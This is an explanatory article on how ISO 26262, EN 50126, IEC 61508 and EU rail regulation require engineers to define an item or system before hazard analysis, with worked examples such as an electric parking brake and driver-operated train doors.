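# Defining the item or system before hazard analysis: ISO 26262, EN 50126 and general-purpose AI models

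## Why safety engineers define the system before looking for hazards

Safety engineers try to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from hurting people. Before they ask what could go wrong, they write a description of the system they are examining. They must write an *item definition* under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and a *system definition* under EN 50126, the European standard for railways. Both are scoping definitions that state what the analysis covers, what the item or system does, what it connects to, where it will operate and what its makers assume about the world around it.

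Defining the system before looking for hazards is mostly common sense. A less obvious consequence is that analysts may never discuss a hazard that lies outside the system description, however thorough their later work.

### The basic terms

A single machine can illustrate nearly all the vocabulary. In its introductory guide to the subject, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), which publishes standards for electrical technology, describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch on the cover cuts the power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops before it can injure anyone.

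*Harm* is injury or damage to health, in this example a bruised or amputated hand. In IEC 61508, the general standard behind both the car and the railway standards, harm also includes damage to property or the environment, according to the definitions that Fowler (2022) reproduces in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. ISO 26262 covers only harm to people. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that damage to the car itself does not count.

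A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The spinning blade is a hazard even if nobody ever touches it. ISO 26262 uses a narrower definition, quoted in the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, in which the potential source of harm must come from malfunctioning behaviour of the item, meaning the system under analysis. Under this definition, a blade that kept turning after the cover opened would be a hazard, but a blade would not be one merely because it was sharp.

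*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. An operator who lifts the cover many times a day runs more risk than one who lifts it less than once a month, and either runs more risk if the likely injury is an amputation rather than a bruise.

A *function* is something the system does. For example, the cover switch and brake together stop the blade, and IEC specifies that they must do so within one second of the cover rising by 5 mm or more.

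The *boundary* separates what the analysis covers from what it treats as surroundings. IEC counts the switch, the circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches), the motor and the brake as parts of the safety system, so the building's power supply is outside the boundary. An *interface* is a point where matter, energy, signals or commands cross the boundary, such as the cable that brings in the power.

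The *operating environment* includes the physical conditions, users, traffic and rules under which the system is meant to work. For the blade machine, it might be a canteen kitchen with wet floors, hurried staff and a rule that they clean the blade after every shift. IEC 61508 interprets environment broadly, and Fowler stresses that it covers legal and maintenance conditions as well as physical ones.

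A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the blade machine, the argument might start with the claim that the canteen's staff can clean it at an acceptable risk, then support that claim with brake tests and failure records for the switch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

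These standards cover only *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. IEC explains the distinction with an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that switches the motor off in time is an example of functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat may protect people against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to an input.

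### One general standard and two families

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. IEC's examples range from crane load indicators to radiotherapy machines. IEC also intended the standard as a basis for committees to write industry-specific standards. It uses safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, to grade how dependably a safety function has to work. For a function that is rarely called on, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure in between one in a hundred and one in ten demands, while SIL 4 allows at most one in ten thousand. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new text clarifies how artificial intelligence, as a class of software, fits into the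 scope.

ISO 26262 is explicitly an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues it through a subcommittee on vehicle electronics. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also covers trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, though not mopeds, and applies to vehicles in series production. It replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least strict) to D (most strict). Car makers use it, and so do their suppliers, because it also regulates their obligations to each other. Schildbach notes that it is not itself law in the United States or the European Union. It still matters in court. In Germany, for example, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of technology at delivery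 made a defect impossible to avoid or detect, and experts tend to treat ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state. A third edition is in preparation, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of its guidelines opened on 14 October 2026.

The railway standards are tied slightly more loosely to the general standard. EN 50126 comes from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, and the current first part is CENELEC's *EN 50126-1:2017* (2018). It sets out how to manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS) together. The international version, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), or IEC 62278-1, derives from the 2017 European text and belongs to a series that forms part of the railway application of IEC 61508. For signalling, communication and processing systems, a supplier that complies with the railway standards should not need a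 further check against IEC 61508. IEC 62278-1 also covers trains and fixed installations, and it applies at every level from a complete railway down to a single component. It provides a process for railway suppliers and "duty holders", the bodies responsible for running the railway, but leaves others to set the safety targets for any given railway.

### The shared order of work

Despite their different histories, all three standards put the same steps in the same order. The names vary.

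| Step | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | IEC 62278-1 (from EN 50126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Concept; overall scope definition | Item definition | Concept; system definition and operational context |
| Find hazards, rate risks | Hazard and risk analysis | Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Set requirements | Overall safety requirements and their allocation | Functional safety concept, then technical safety concept | System requirements; architecture and apportionment |
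| Build | Realisation | Hardware and software development | Design and implementation; manufacture; integration |
| Demonstrate | Safety validation | Integration testing; safety validation | System validation; system acceptance |

Fowler illustrates the early steps with an invented case, the safety of people crossing a busy road. The engineers first decide what they are analysing. Fowler chooses the flow of traffic and treats the pedestrians as part of its environment, because the traffic endangers the pedestrians and not the other way round. The engineers then gather facts: the types of vehicle, the width of the road, the speed limit, a school nearby, and the ages and habits of the people who cross. Next they identify the main hazard, which is that drivers and pedestrians intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. From this they derive a requirement to keep vehicles and pedestrians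 apart in time or space. They choose between a signal-controlled crossing, a footbridge and a bypass only after setting this requirement, and then work out details such as how long the traffic must wait.

The steps are less orderly in real projects. According to a note in IEC 61508, engineers may have to go back and forth several times between the scope and the hazard analysis. Although the safety case comes last in the table, Feakins and colleagues insist that engineers should build it up from the start of development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. In their account, though, safety management always begins with the system and its context, together with the identification of hazards and risks.

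### Why the definition has to come first

Engineers can't judge whether something is safe until they know what it is and where it will be used. According to the IEC, nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and the environment it interacts with. In the blade machine example, two identical machines, with the same switch and brake, can need different levels of safety integrity if one canteen cleans the blade every hour and the other once a month. An engineer who inspected only the hardware would miss this difference. Similarly, where there are few vehicles and pedestrians, drivers' ordinary care may already keep the risk tolerable, so Fowler would expect no special crossing to be necessary. As traffic and pedestrian numbers rise, the same care becomes much less effective.

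Fowler gives the point a more exact form with a small equation for how much a protective system reduces risk:

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

The left-hand side, δR(act), is the risk reduction people actually get. The first term on the right, δR(max), is the reduction they would get if the protective system never failed. Fowler then subtracts δR(c), the new risk that arises when the system does the wrong thing (a crossing that shows "go" to pedestrians and cars at once), and δR(l), the protection lost when it does nothing. The remaining risk is the original risk minus δR(act).

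An engineer can learn a lot about the last two terms by studying how the equipment fails, but not about the size of the original risk or δR(max), which depend on the traffic, the road and the people. For example, a crossing signal with perfect electronics does not protect people who cross fifty metres away. Studying failures alone therefore cannot show that the remaining risk is tolerable. A scoping definition is supposed to supply the missing facts. Fowler thinks that parts of the transport sector have missed this and spent too much effort on reliability. For railways, this criticism concerns the 1999 edition of EN 50126, not the current 2017 edition.

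### The power to leave things out

Defining the system makes the hazard analysis possible, but also limits it. Fowler separates deciding what the system and its environment are from deciding how much of them the analysis will examine. For the road crossing, Fowler suggests that an engineer might want to consider hazards to pedestrians only inside the designated crossing area. The analysis would exclude hazards that the traffic does not cause, collisions between vehicles, and vehicles that run into areas reserved for pedestrians.

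These limits are reasonable, and the work would never end without some, but they exclude certain accidents before anyone has judged how likely or severe they are. If the engineers install a signal, a driver brakes for it and the car behind does not stop in time, the signal has contributed to the accident. The accident is still out of scope because it is a collision between vehicles. Fowler lists cyclists among the vehicles that make up the traffic, so on a literal reading, a lorry hitting a cyclist on the crossing would also be out of scope.

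In Fowler's account, engineers set the system's limits to suit the safety function they want to specify, so they start looking for hazards with a solution already in mind. The company that writes the definition often also wants to sell or operate the system, and a narrower scope means less work and fewer awkward findings. It can leave hazards out in good faith, because people tend to describe a system by what they built it to do. Engineers can correct an omission by revising the scope after the hazard analysis, but they are unlikely to notice it if the analysis stayed within the original scope. Safety engineers have long asked who decides which hazards belong in the analysis, and Feakins and colleagues think this question becomes pressing once a regulator has to evaluate the safety case, including for the most capable AI models.

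## The item definition in ISO 26262

Engineers applying ISO 26262 start to settle which hazards to analyze when they choose an *item* and describe it in writing. Clause 5 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) gives the rules for this description in about one page. Engineers get far more guidance on finding and rating hazards, with about seven pages in the next clause, on hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and nine more in an annex.

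### What counts as an item

An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that carries out all or part of a vehicle-level function and to which engineers apply ISO 26262. A vehicle-level function is something the whole car does, such as slowing down, changing direction or staying put on a hill. According to *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), a customer can observe such a function, and implementing it may take more than one item. A voltage regulator can't be an item by itself, because no driver would notice its function.

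Mohan's (2018) thesis, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, reproduces an older definition of an item that mentions only a function, not part of one. The newer wording lets a company define an item that covers only part of what a driver would regard as a single function.

The standard has separate terms for what is inside an item. A *system* has at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator (a device that moves or changes something). A *component* is a smaller unit made up of hardware parts or software units. *Element* is the general word for a system or any piece of one. If the item is an electric parking brake, the switch, the control unit and the motors that squeeze the rear brakes form a system. The control unit is a component, a transistor inside it is a hardware part, and the routine that checks the car's speed is a software unit.

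Not everyone uses these terms as the standard does. Mohan treats "element" and "component" as synonyms, and *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy* proposes improvements to the diagram in Part 10 that shows how the terms relate. Schildbach uses "item" for the function as seen from outside and "system" for the hardware and software that realise it. This doesn't quite match the standard, in which an item consists of systems, but his distinction is still useful for writing the item definition because it makes engineers describe what the car should do before describing the parts.

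### What clause 5 requires

According to the standard, as quoted in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy*, the item definition specifies the item, its functionality, and its dependencies on and interaction with the driver, the environment and other items. Clause 5 divides this into what the company already knows about the item or requires of it, and the item's boundary. Electric power steering, in which a motor adds force when the driver turns the wheel, can illustrate most of the entries.

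The engineers have to describe the item's behaviour at vehicle level, including its operating modes. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls this the functional concept and interprets a malfunction as a departure from the behaviour the engineers specified. A vague description therefore gives later analysts little to compare the item's actual behaviour against. Suppose the engineers write only that the steering "assists the driver". A motor that gave full assistance at 130 km/h, when a light touch could send the car into the next lane, would still fit that description. If they write that assistance falls as speed rises, the same behaviour is a malfunction.

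Where relevant, the item definition also specifies how well and how dependably the function must work. But ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, so it provides no way to judge whether these targets are good enough.

Another entry lists the legal requirements and standards that apply. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) points out that ISO 26262 focuses on requirements from regulation and other standards, and gives no central role to the wider needs of the people a vehicle affects. For example, a blind pedestrian's need to hear an electric car approaching would enter the definition through a regulation on warning sounds, or possibly not at all.

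The engineers must then record constraints on the item, including the operating environment. For power steering, these might include the temperature under the bonnet and the salt on winter roads. The relevant constraints depend heavily on the item. Menzel and colleagues compare an automated driving function for motorways with one for parking garages. Engineers need words for road geometry, other traffic and weather to describe the motorway function's environment. For the garage function, they need words for the layout of the building, and weather may be irrelevant unless the function is used on an open roof level.

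Clause 5 also covers failures and hazards that the company already knows about. The company can list these before the hazard analysis because car makers rarely design a system from scratch. If an earlier steering motor sometimes cut out when it overheated, the new team should know this from the start. Mohan developed a method for extracting such information from existing components. One source is the diagnostic specification, which links each fault that a vehicle's computers can detect to the test that detects it and to its effect on the vehicle's functions.

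The engineers set the boundary by listing the elements inside it and the interfaces across it. They also state what the item needs from other items and what other items need from it. For example, power steering needs the car's speed, which usually comes from the braking system, and a lane-keeping function needs the power steering to turn the wheels. The second dependency is easier to overlook because the steering works without lane-keeping. A steering team that doesn't know about it may change how quickly the motor responds and disrupt a function that another team owns.

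The last part of defining the item's boundary covers how the item's behaviour affects the vehicle, how functions are distributed among the systems involved, and which operational scenarios affect the item. Menzel and colleagues recommend describing the scenarios in plain words at this stage so that experts from different fields can discuss them. In one of their examples, a car follows a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway.

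*Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* shows that several of these entries also belong to the "operational concept" of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general systems engineering standard. A company that follows both standards may therefore already have much of the content in other documents.

### Who writes the definition and who uses it

Clause 5 doesn't specify who writes the item definition. ISO expects companies to fit the standard into their own development processes, so practice varies. Mohan's method has separate roles for architects (who work on the vehicle's electronics as a whole), experts in particular technologies, and safety engineers. An item definition probably needs all three. For power steering, the architect knows which computer sends the speed signal, the motor expert knows what happens at −30 °C, and the safety engineer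 knows what the hazard analysis will require. If a supplier makes the steering, the knowledge is also divided between companies. Part 8 of the standard, now in draft as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), has requirements for projects that several companies share.

Much of the information is uncertain when the work starts. Mohan separates information that new knowledge could change from information that engineers treat as certain for an analysis, which includes assumptions as well as known facts. This is realistic, because once an assumption is in the item definition, the people who do the next step tend to treat it as fact. In case studies with senior architects at Scania, Mohan's method revealed weaknesses in the vehicle architecture that earlier, less systematic methods had missed.

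The engineers who carry out the HARA are the first to use the finished item definition. They have to combine operational situations, operating modes and malfunctioning behaviour, as *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) explains. The item definition states the modes and the intended behaviour, and the engineers can work out many of the situations from the environment and scenarios it describes.

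Test engineers use the item definition much later. Menzel and colleagues describe how a scenario in it becomes a test in three stages. The scenario starts as a sentence, such as "the car is parked on a steep street". During technical development, engineers turn the sentence into ranges of physical values, perhaps a slope of 10% to 20% and a load of zero to 500 kg. For the test, they pick exact values from those ranges, say 18% and 450 kg. If nobody thought of steep streets when writing the item definition, the tests might not include one.

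### An item definition for an electric parking brake

The following table is an invented item definition for a simple electric parking brake. A real one would be longer, and its figures would come from the manufacturer. Only the requirement to hold the car on a 20% slope comes from an actual regulation.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Electric parking brake of a passenger car with an automatic gearbox |
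| F1: apply on request | When the driver pulls the switch and the car is stationary, the item clamps both rear wheels within 1 second. It keeps them clamped without electrical power. |
| F2: release on request | When the driver pushes the switch with the ignition on and a foot on the brake pedal, the item frees both rear wheels within 1 second. |
| F3: release automatically on driving off | When the driver's door is shut, the belt is fastened, the car is in gear and the driver presses the accelerator, the item frees both rear wheels as soon as the engine is pulling hard enough to stop the car rolling back. |
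| Operating modes | Applied; released; changing between the two; fault (the item stays as it is and reports the fault) |
| Legal requirements | UN Regulation No. 13-H on passenger car brakes: the parking brake must hold the fully loaded car on a 20% slope, facing up or down |
| Elements inside the boundary | Switch; control unit and its software; two electric motors with gears, one at each rear wheel; the wiring between them |
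| Neighbouring elements outside it | Brake calipers, pads and discs; battery; dashboard; engine and gearbox |
| Interfaces, incoming | Driver's hand on the switch; 12-volt power; messages giving speed, slope, ignition, brake pedal, accelerator, engine torque, gear, door and belt |
| Interfaces, outgoing | Force on the brake pads; messages giving the state of the brake and any fault |
| What it needs from other items | Speed, slope and brake pedal position from the foot brake system; accelerator, torque and gear from the engine and gearbox controls; ignition, door and belt status from the body electronics |
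| What other items need from it | The state of the brake, so that the dashboard can show it and the engine controls can limit torque while the brake is on |
| Operating environment | −40 to +85 °C; water, dirt and road salt; public roads and car parks with slopes of up to 20%; any licensed driver |
| Known failures | The clamping force drops as hot brakes cool after parking; the brake stays partly on and overheats during driving |
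| Operational scenarios | Parking on a steep street and walking away; starting uphill in a queue of traffic; waiting with the engine running while a passenger loads the boot; manoeuvring in a tight garage |
| Assumptions | A1: the driver applies the brake before leaving the car. A2: the driver is in the driver's seat whenever the brake releases. A3: the speed message never reads zero while the car is moving. A4: the pads and discs provide the expected friction. A5: if the driver pulls the switch while the car is moving, the foot brake system handles the request. |

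The switch, control unit and motors are the sensor, controller and actuator that a system must have. What else to include was less obvious. The motors press on the same calipers and pads as the foot brake, so the engineers could have put these inside the boundary, but they assigned them to the foot brake system. The condition of the pads therefore appears in the definition only as assumption A4. This is reasonable if the foot brake team knows about A4 and has considered how worn pads behave on a steep street overnight, but much less so if each team believes the other has done this.

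F3, which releases the brake automatically to save the driver a button press, accounts for most of the incoming messages and therefore for much of the document. The item can apply the brake using little more than the switch, the speed and the slope. To release it automatically, the item must use signals from other systems to estimate whether somebody is in the driver's seat and wants to drive away.

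A careful reviewer would probably object to A3. Many cars calculate their speed from wheel rotation, and on ice the wheels can lock while the car slides, so the speed message might read zero. The engineers can address this only because the assumption was written down. They could look for a better source of speed information, or they could rewrite the assumption and ask the HARA team to consider the case.

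A1 reflects a decision about functions. This brake never applies itself, so if a driver forgets to apply it and the car rolls away, the item has behaved as its definition specifies. A manufacturer could add a fourth function that applies the brake when the driver opens the door. The HARA team would then have to consider failures of that function too.

### Revising the definition

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers configuration management, which tracks which version of each document belongs to which version of the product, and change management, the procedure for assessing and approving changes. Part 3 applies to changes to existing systems as well as to new designs. When a company changes an existing system, it matches the amount of safety work to the change, so a new type of plastic for the switch would not normally require the engineers to redo the safety work from the beginning.

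A change that adds little or no hardware can still be important, however. Suppose the manufacturer later lets owners stand outside the car and use a phone to move it out of a narrow garage. This feature adds no parts to the parking brake, but A2 is now false, since the brake must release with nobody in the driver's seat. The belt and door conditions in F3 also no longer make sense. The engineers would have to revise the functions, interfaces, scenarios and assumptions, and then repeat the parts of the HARA that relied on them.

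### What is the item in an automated vehicle?

The parking brake suits clause 5 because it has a clear purpose and mostly its own parts. Ward (2025), who heads functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, writes in *Developments in ISO 26262* that ISO developed the concept of an item with this type of product in mind, and gives braking and steering as examples. In many newer cars, a few central computers run the software for many functions, so the parking brake's control unit might be one program among many on a shared computer. Ward asks what the item is in such a car and how engineers should set the scope of their safety work. They can still define the parking brake by its function, but the item then includes only part of a computer, and they must show that the other programs cannot interfere with the brake.

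Automated driving makes the item harder to define because almost everything in the vehicle contributes to driving. Engineers could define the item as one feature, as the entire vehicle, or as the vehicle and the people and computers that support it remotely.

A single feature is the easiest item to handle. Engineers who define a motorway driving function as the item can concentrate on lanes, junctions and other traffic, and leave the parking function to another team. In a conventional car, this division works partly because a human driver connects the features and deals with unexpected failures. Mohan notes that automated driving removes this fallback. If the motorway function switches off at an exit before the city function is ready, nobody in the car may be able to take over, and the fault might not belong to either item. Engineers who anticipate the handover could define it as an interface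 between the two items.

Schildbach treats the whole automated vehicle as the item, so that the safety concept also covers the controller that makes the driving decisions. This makes the item definition very difficult to complete, because the vehicle has to cope with different roads, weather, animals, other drivers and broken equipment. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements explodes and could become infinite. Menzel and colleagues also consider a complete set of requirements impossible for higher levels of automation.

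The whole-vehicle approach is more practical for a vehicle with a narrow use, which encounters fewer kinds of scenes than a taxi that goes anywhere in a city. A German research project developed an unmanned vehicle to protect roadworks on the hard shoulder of motorways. Menzel and colleagues report that, because its use was so limited, the researchers could combine all the elements of their scenarios with descriptions of functional failures. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) explains that the hazard analysis needs a description of the scene around the vehicle, or at least the relevant parts of it, which the item definition can provide.

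*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applies system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a technique for finding how accidents can arise from the way parts of a system control one another, to a fully automated vehicle. Engineers use its first step to state the item's purpose, content and functional requirements, and its later steps to find hazards. This gives the item definition a more systematic structure, but engineers still have to choose how much of the world to include.

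*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes the broadest option, defining the item as the vehicle plus the infrastructure that supports it while it runs, but acknowledges that the standard permits other interpretations. One objection is that Part 3 applies to systems "installed in series production road vehicles", and a control room isn't installed in a vehicle. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design or its performance is inadequate. Its scope includes remote operation, remote assistance and communication with a back office, wherever these can influence the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so on a narrow reading of both standards, a broken server that sends one car's instructions to another might not clearly fall under either.

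The choice of boundary affects what the engineers have to analyse and control. For example, a driverless taxi might stop behind a parked lorry and receive permission to pass from a remote assistant three seconds late, when another car is already coming the other way. If the remote support is inside the boundary, the delay is a malfunction of the item, and the engineers have to analyse it and set a limit. If the remote support is outside, the item definition contains an interface and perhaps an assumption that messages arrive within half a second. The engineers can still design the taxi to ignore old messages, but they don't directly control the network or the assistant's workload, so somebody else must make sure that the assumption remains true.

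The definition of an item doesn't settle whether a self-driving taxi's remote staff belong inside it, but its emphasis on functions suggests a reasonable rule. If the taxi can always stop safely without help and uses remote staff only to get moving again, engineers can probably leave the staff outside the item and treat their instructions as an input to check. If the taxi needs a person watching remotely to carry passengers safely, that person and the connecting equipment help carry out the function, and leaving them out of the analysis is hard to justify.

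### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole series, and most of the parts whose status is public reached the draft enquiry stage in October 2026, when national standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. On 14 October, ISO put the guidelines, Part 8 and the hardware part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), to the vote. Parts 7, 8 and 9 opened for public comment in Britain the same day, according to BSI's *AUE/32/1* committee page. The twelve-week ballots should close around 6 January 2027. Ward, writing when the revision had just begun, expected publication in the last quarter of 2027.

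The current revision renames Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", which matches the titles of the parts on the system, hardware and software levels. ISO began revising Part 3 on 21 October 2024. The German standards institute DIN still lists it as a working draft, an earlier stage than the enquiry, but that entry may be out of date because the rest of the series is further along.

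The draft of Part 4 still covers item integration, testing and safety validation, so it gives no sign that Part 3 will take over this work, as Part 3's new title might suggest. The catalogue entries for the third edition don't describe any change to clause 5. The definition of "item" could change separately, because it is in the Part 1 vocabulary, which ISO has also issued as a draft. Until ISO publishes the new edition, engineers who start a project will write their item definitions under the 2018 clause.

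## The system definition in EN 50126 and European rail law

Railway engineers write their system definition in the second of EN 50126's twelve phases, which run from concept to decommissioning. EN 50126 covers this step at greater length than ISO 26262 covers its counterpart. IEC 62278-1, the international version of EN 50126, has about four pages on system definition, as many as on risk analysis. The railway definition can also include more than the one in ISO 26262, because a system may consist of drivers, signallers and the rules they follow as well as equipment.

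### Phase 2 of the life cycle

Phase 1 produces an outline of the project. In phase 2, "System definition and operational context", engineers turn the outline into a description that others can analyse. Phase 3 is risk analysis and evaluation. CENELEC circulated a draft of the second part of EN 50126 for comment in 2015, two years before the final text. In that draft, engineers derive the risk analysis from the system definition, and its boundary limits where they look for hazards.

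Metrolinx, the Ontario government's transit agency, bases its procedures on EN 50126-1:2017, so its *System Definition* (2023) gives a good idea of what phase 2 involves. The aims of this phase are to describe what the system is and does, clarify its boundary, inputs and outputs, and set the scope of the risk analysis. Engineers describe the functions, interfaces, operating modes and maintenance conditions, review experience with similar systems, and write down their assumptions. Phase 2 also produces two plans, one for managing safety and one for managing reliability, availability and maintainability.

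Engineers also describe the system's *mission profile*, the range of conditions they expect in service, such as loads, speeds, distances and stops. A metro train might open its doors 600 times a day and an intercity train 20 times, so a door mechanism that suits the intercity train could wear out quickly on the metro.

Metrolinx's *RAMS Process Standard* (2023), which the agency has since rescinded, reproduces the main definitions from EN 50126-1:2017. A system is a set of interrelated elements that engineers consider as a whole, in a defined context, separately from its environment. A function is an action or activity, performed by equipment, people or both, that produces a defined output in response to a defined input. Checking that the platform edge is clear is therefore a function whether a camera or a guard does it.

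A hazard is a "condition that could lead to an accident". This definition doesn't require a malfunction, unlike the one in ISO 26262. A wide gap between a train and a curved platform is a hazard even if both match their drawings exactly.

CENELEC's draft recommends leaving the technical design out of the first risk assessment where possible. Engineers treat the system as a black box and look for functions and hazards only at its boundary. One advantage is that the list of hazards stays valid when the technology changes. "The doors open while the train is moving" is a hazard whether the supplier chooses electric or pneumatic doors. A later analysis covers the hazards that a particular design creates, such as a leak in an air pipe.

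### One party's system is another party's subsystem

EN 50126 defines a subsystem as a part of a system that is itself a system, so different kinds of companies can use the standard. For a brake supplier, the system under consideration is the brake, and the rest of the train is its environment. For the train builder, the system is the train, and for the railway's operator, it may be a whole line with its trains, stations and staff. Each company needs its own system definition with a different boundary.

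The same event then has a different role at each level. In an example from CENELEC's draft, a train moves unintentionally, which the train builder treats as a hazard, visible at the boundary of the train. The consequences depend on the railway around it. If passengers are boarding, somebody might fall. One level down, a brake that releases by itself is a hazard for the brake supplier, but for the train builder it is only one possible cause of unintended movement. The draft states generally that a hazard at the level of the system under consideration is a cause at the level of the railway. It therefore recommends that the hazard log, which tracks hazards and what engineers have done about them, also be arranged in a hierarchy.

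Nesting also divides the work. Under CENELEC's 2015 draft of Part 1, the duty holder that runs the railway is mainly responsible for assessing risks at the railway level. It gives the supplier a list of hazards and a set of safety requirements, and the supplier looks for causes inside its own product. The supplier may find that it can't meet a requirement alone, or that its design introduces a new hazard. It may also need to impose *application conditions*, which the draft defines as conditions that people must meet to integrate and operate the system safely. Speed limits and maintenance intervals are examples. The duty holder then has to revise its risk assessment.

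This division of labour is sensible because a brake supplier knows little about crowding at stations and an operator knows little about valves. But it depends on the definitions fitting together. As with the worn pads in the parking brake example, each company may believe that another is dealing with a problem. CENELEC's draft warns that each project must assign responsibilities clearly to avoid gaps and overlaps.

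Under Metrolinx's *Preliminary System Definition* (2023), each project's early definition feeds into a definition of the whole railway, so that engineers can consider several projects together. Suppose one project lengthens the trains and another moves a platform closer to a level crossing. Each change might be harmless by itself, but together they could leave the back of a stopped train across the road. Neither project team would necessarily notice this from its own definition.

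### The seven points in European law

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes a system definition compulsory for many changes to railways. EN 50126 doesn't itself require railways to do anything. According to BSI's summary of its first part, the standard contains no certification rules or approval process. The regulation's articles and annexes don't mention EN 50126, but its process follows the same order as the standard's.

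The regulation applies to the "proposer" of a change, which may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. It defines a system as any part of the railway that undergoes a technical, operational or organisational change. A new rule for dispatching trains could therefore be the subject of a system definition even if it requires no new equipment.

Not every change needs a system definition. If a change affects safety and no national rule determines whether it is "significant", the proposer decides using expert judgement. The criteria are the worst credible consequence of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and the combined effect of recent changes that seemed too small to count. For a significant change, the proposer must follow the full process, starting with the definition. Otherwise,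 it only has to document the reasons for its decision. The proposer therefore judges a change's significance before it has to define the system properly.

Point 2.1.2 of Annex I lists seven issues that the definition must address at a minimum. In a hypothetical example, a train operator wants drivers to take over closing the doors from guards. Cameras on the outside of the train will show the platform on screens in the cab.

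The first point is the system's *objective*, or intended purpose. Here it might be to let the driver close the doors and depart without trapping or dragging anyone. The objective describes what the system should do, so "to reduce staff costs" doesn't qualify, even if that is the real reason for the project.

The second covers *functions and elements*, including human, technical and operational elements where relevant. The functions are to show the driver every door, to close the doors, and to prevent departure until they have locked. The elements include the cameras, the screens, the driver and the dispatch procedure. The operator has to cover more than the electronics because the driver now performs part of the function. The definition is therefore broader than a description of a "technical system", a term the regulation explicitly defines to exclude human operators and their actions.

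The third part of the definition is the *boundary*, including other systems that interact with this one. The operator might include the cameras, screens, door controls and the driver's dispatch duties, and exclude the platform, signals and motors. Wherever it draws the boundary, it must still manage the risks of integrating the change into the whole railway.

The fourth point is the *interfaces*, both physical and functional. The cable that powers the cameras is a physical interface. A message that the train is stationary is a functional input, and a message that the doors are locked is a functional output. The regulation also has a general definition of interfaces, which covers points of interaction where different parties in the rail sector work together to manage risks. If another company owns the stations and maintains the platform lights, the operator has an interface with that company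 even though nothing connects the lights to the train.

The fifth point is the *environment*. The regulation's examples are heat, shocks, vibration, electromagnetic interference and operational use. Low sun could dazzle a camera, and vibration could loosen it. Operational use is easy to overlook among the physical effects, but it might include the most difficult case, a platform packed with people after a football match. The environment also matters because a later project can rely on an accepted assessment only if the conditions are the same.

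The sixth point is *existing safety measures* and, after any necessary iterations, the safety requirements identified in the risk assessment. The train may already have doors that reopen when they touch an obstacle. During the risk assessment, somebody might realise that a frozen picture is more dangerous than no picture, because the driver could mistake a ten-second-old image of an empty platform for a live one. The operator would then add a requirement that the screen go blank if the picture stops updating.

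The last point is the "assumptions that determine the limits for the risk assessment". The operator might assume that the platform lights work, that trains stop within two metres of the correct mark, and that drivers have time to look at every picture. Each assumption shortens the analysis by removing a set of cases. If the lights fail one evening, the driver of a full train may be looking at a dark screen in a situation the risk assessment does not cover.

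The regulation provides some protection against forgotten assumptions. The proposer must enter in the hazard record any assumptions it identifies during the risk assessment. It must also give the independent assessor access to all assumptions relevant to integration, operation or maintenance, including those it made while defining the system. When it estimates risks explicitly, minor changes in its assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. This last rule is more useful for numerical assumptions, such as the two metres, than for those that are either true or false.

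The Commission amended the regulation in 2015, mainly to revise the numerical targets for failures of technical systems, but left the seven points unchanged. The consolidated text of 3 August 2015 includes this amendment but has no legal effect of its own. A company that relies on it should check the Official Journal of the European Union for later amendments or a replacement.

### What Metrolinx asks for

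Metrolinx turns these general requirements into a document with nine headings: project goals and purpose; general description; functions and subsystems; boundaries and interfaces; operational and maintenance requirements; environment; safety measures and requirements; assumptions; and the scope of the system hazard analysis. Most match the European list closely. Under the last heading, the document states explicitly what the hazard analysis is supposed to cover, whereas the European list leaves this to the assumptions.

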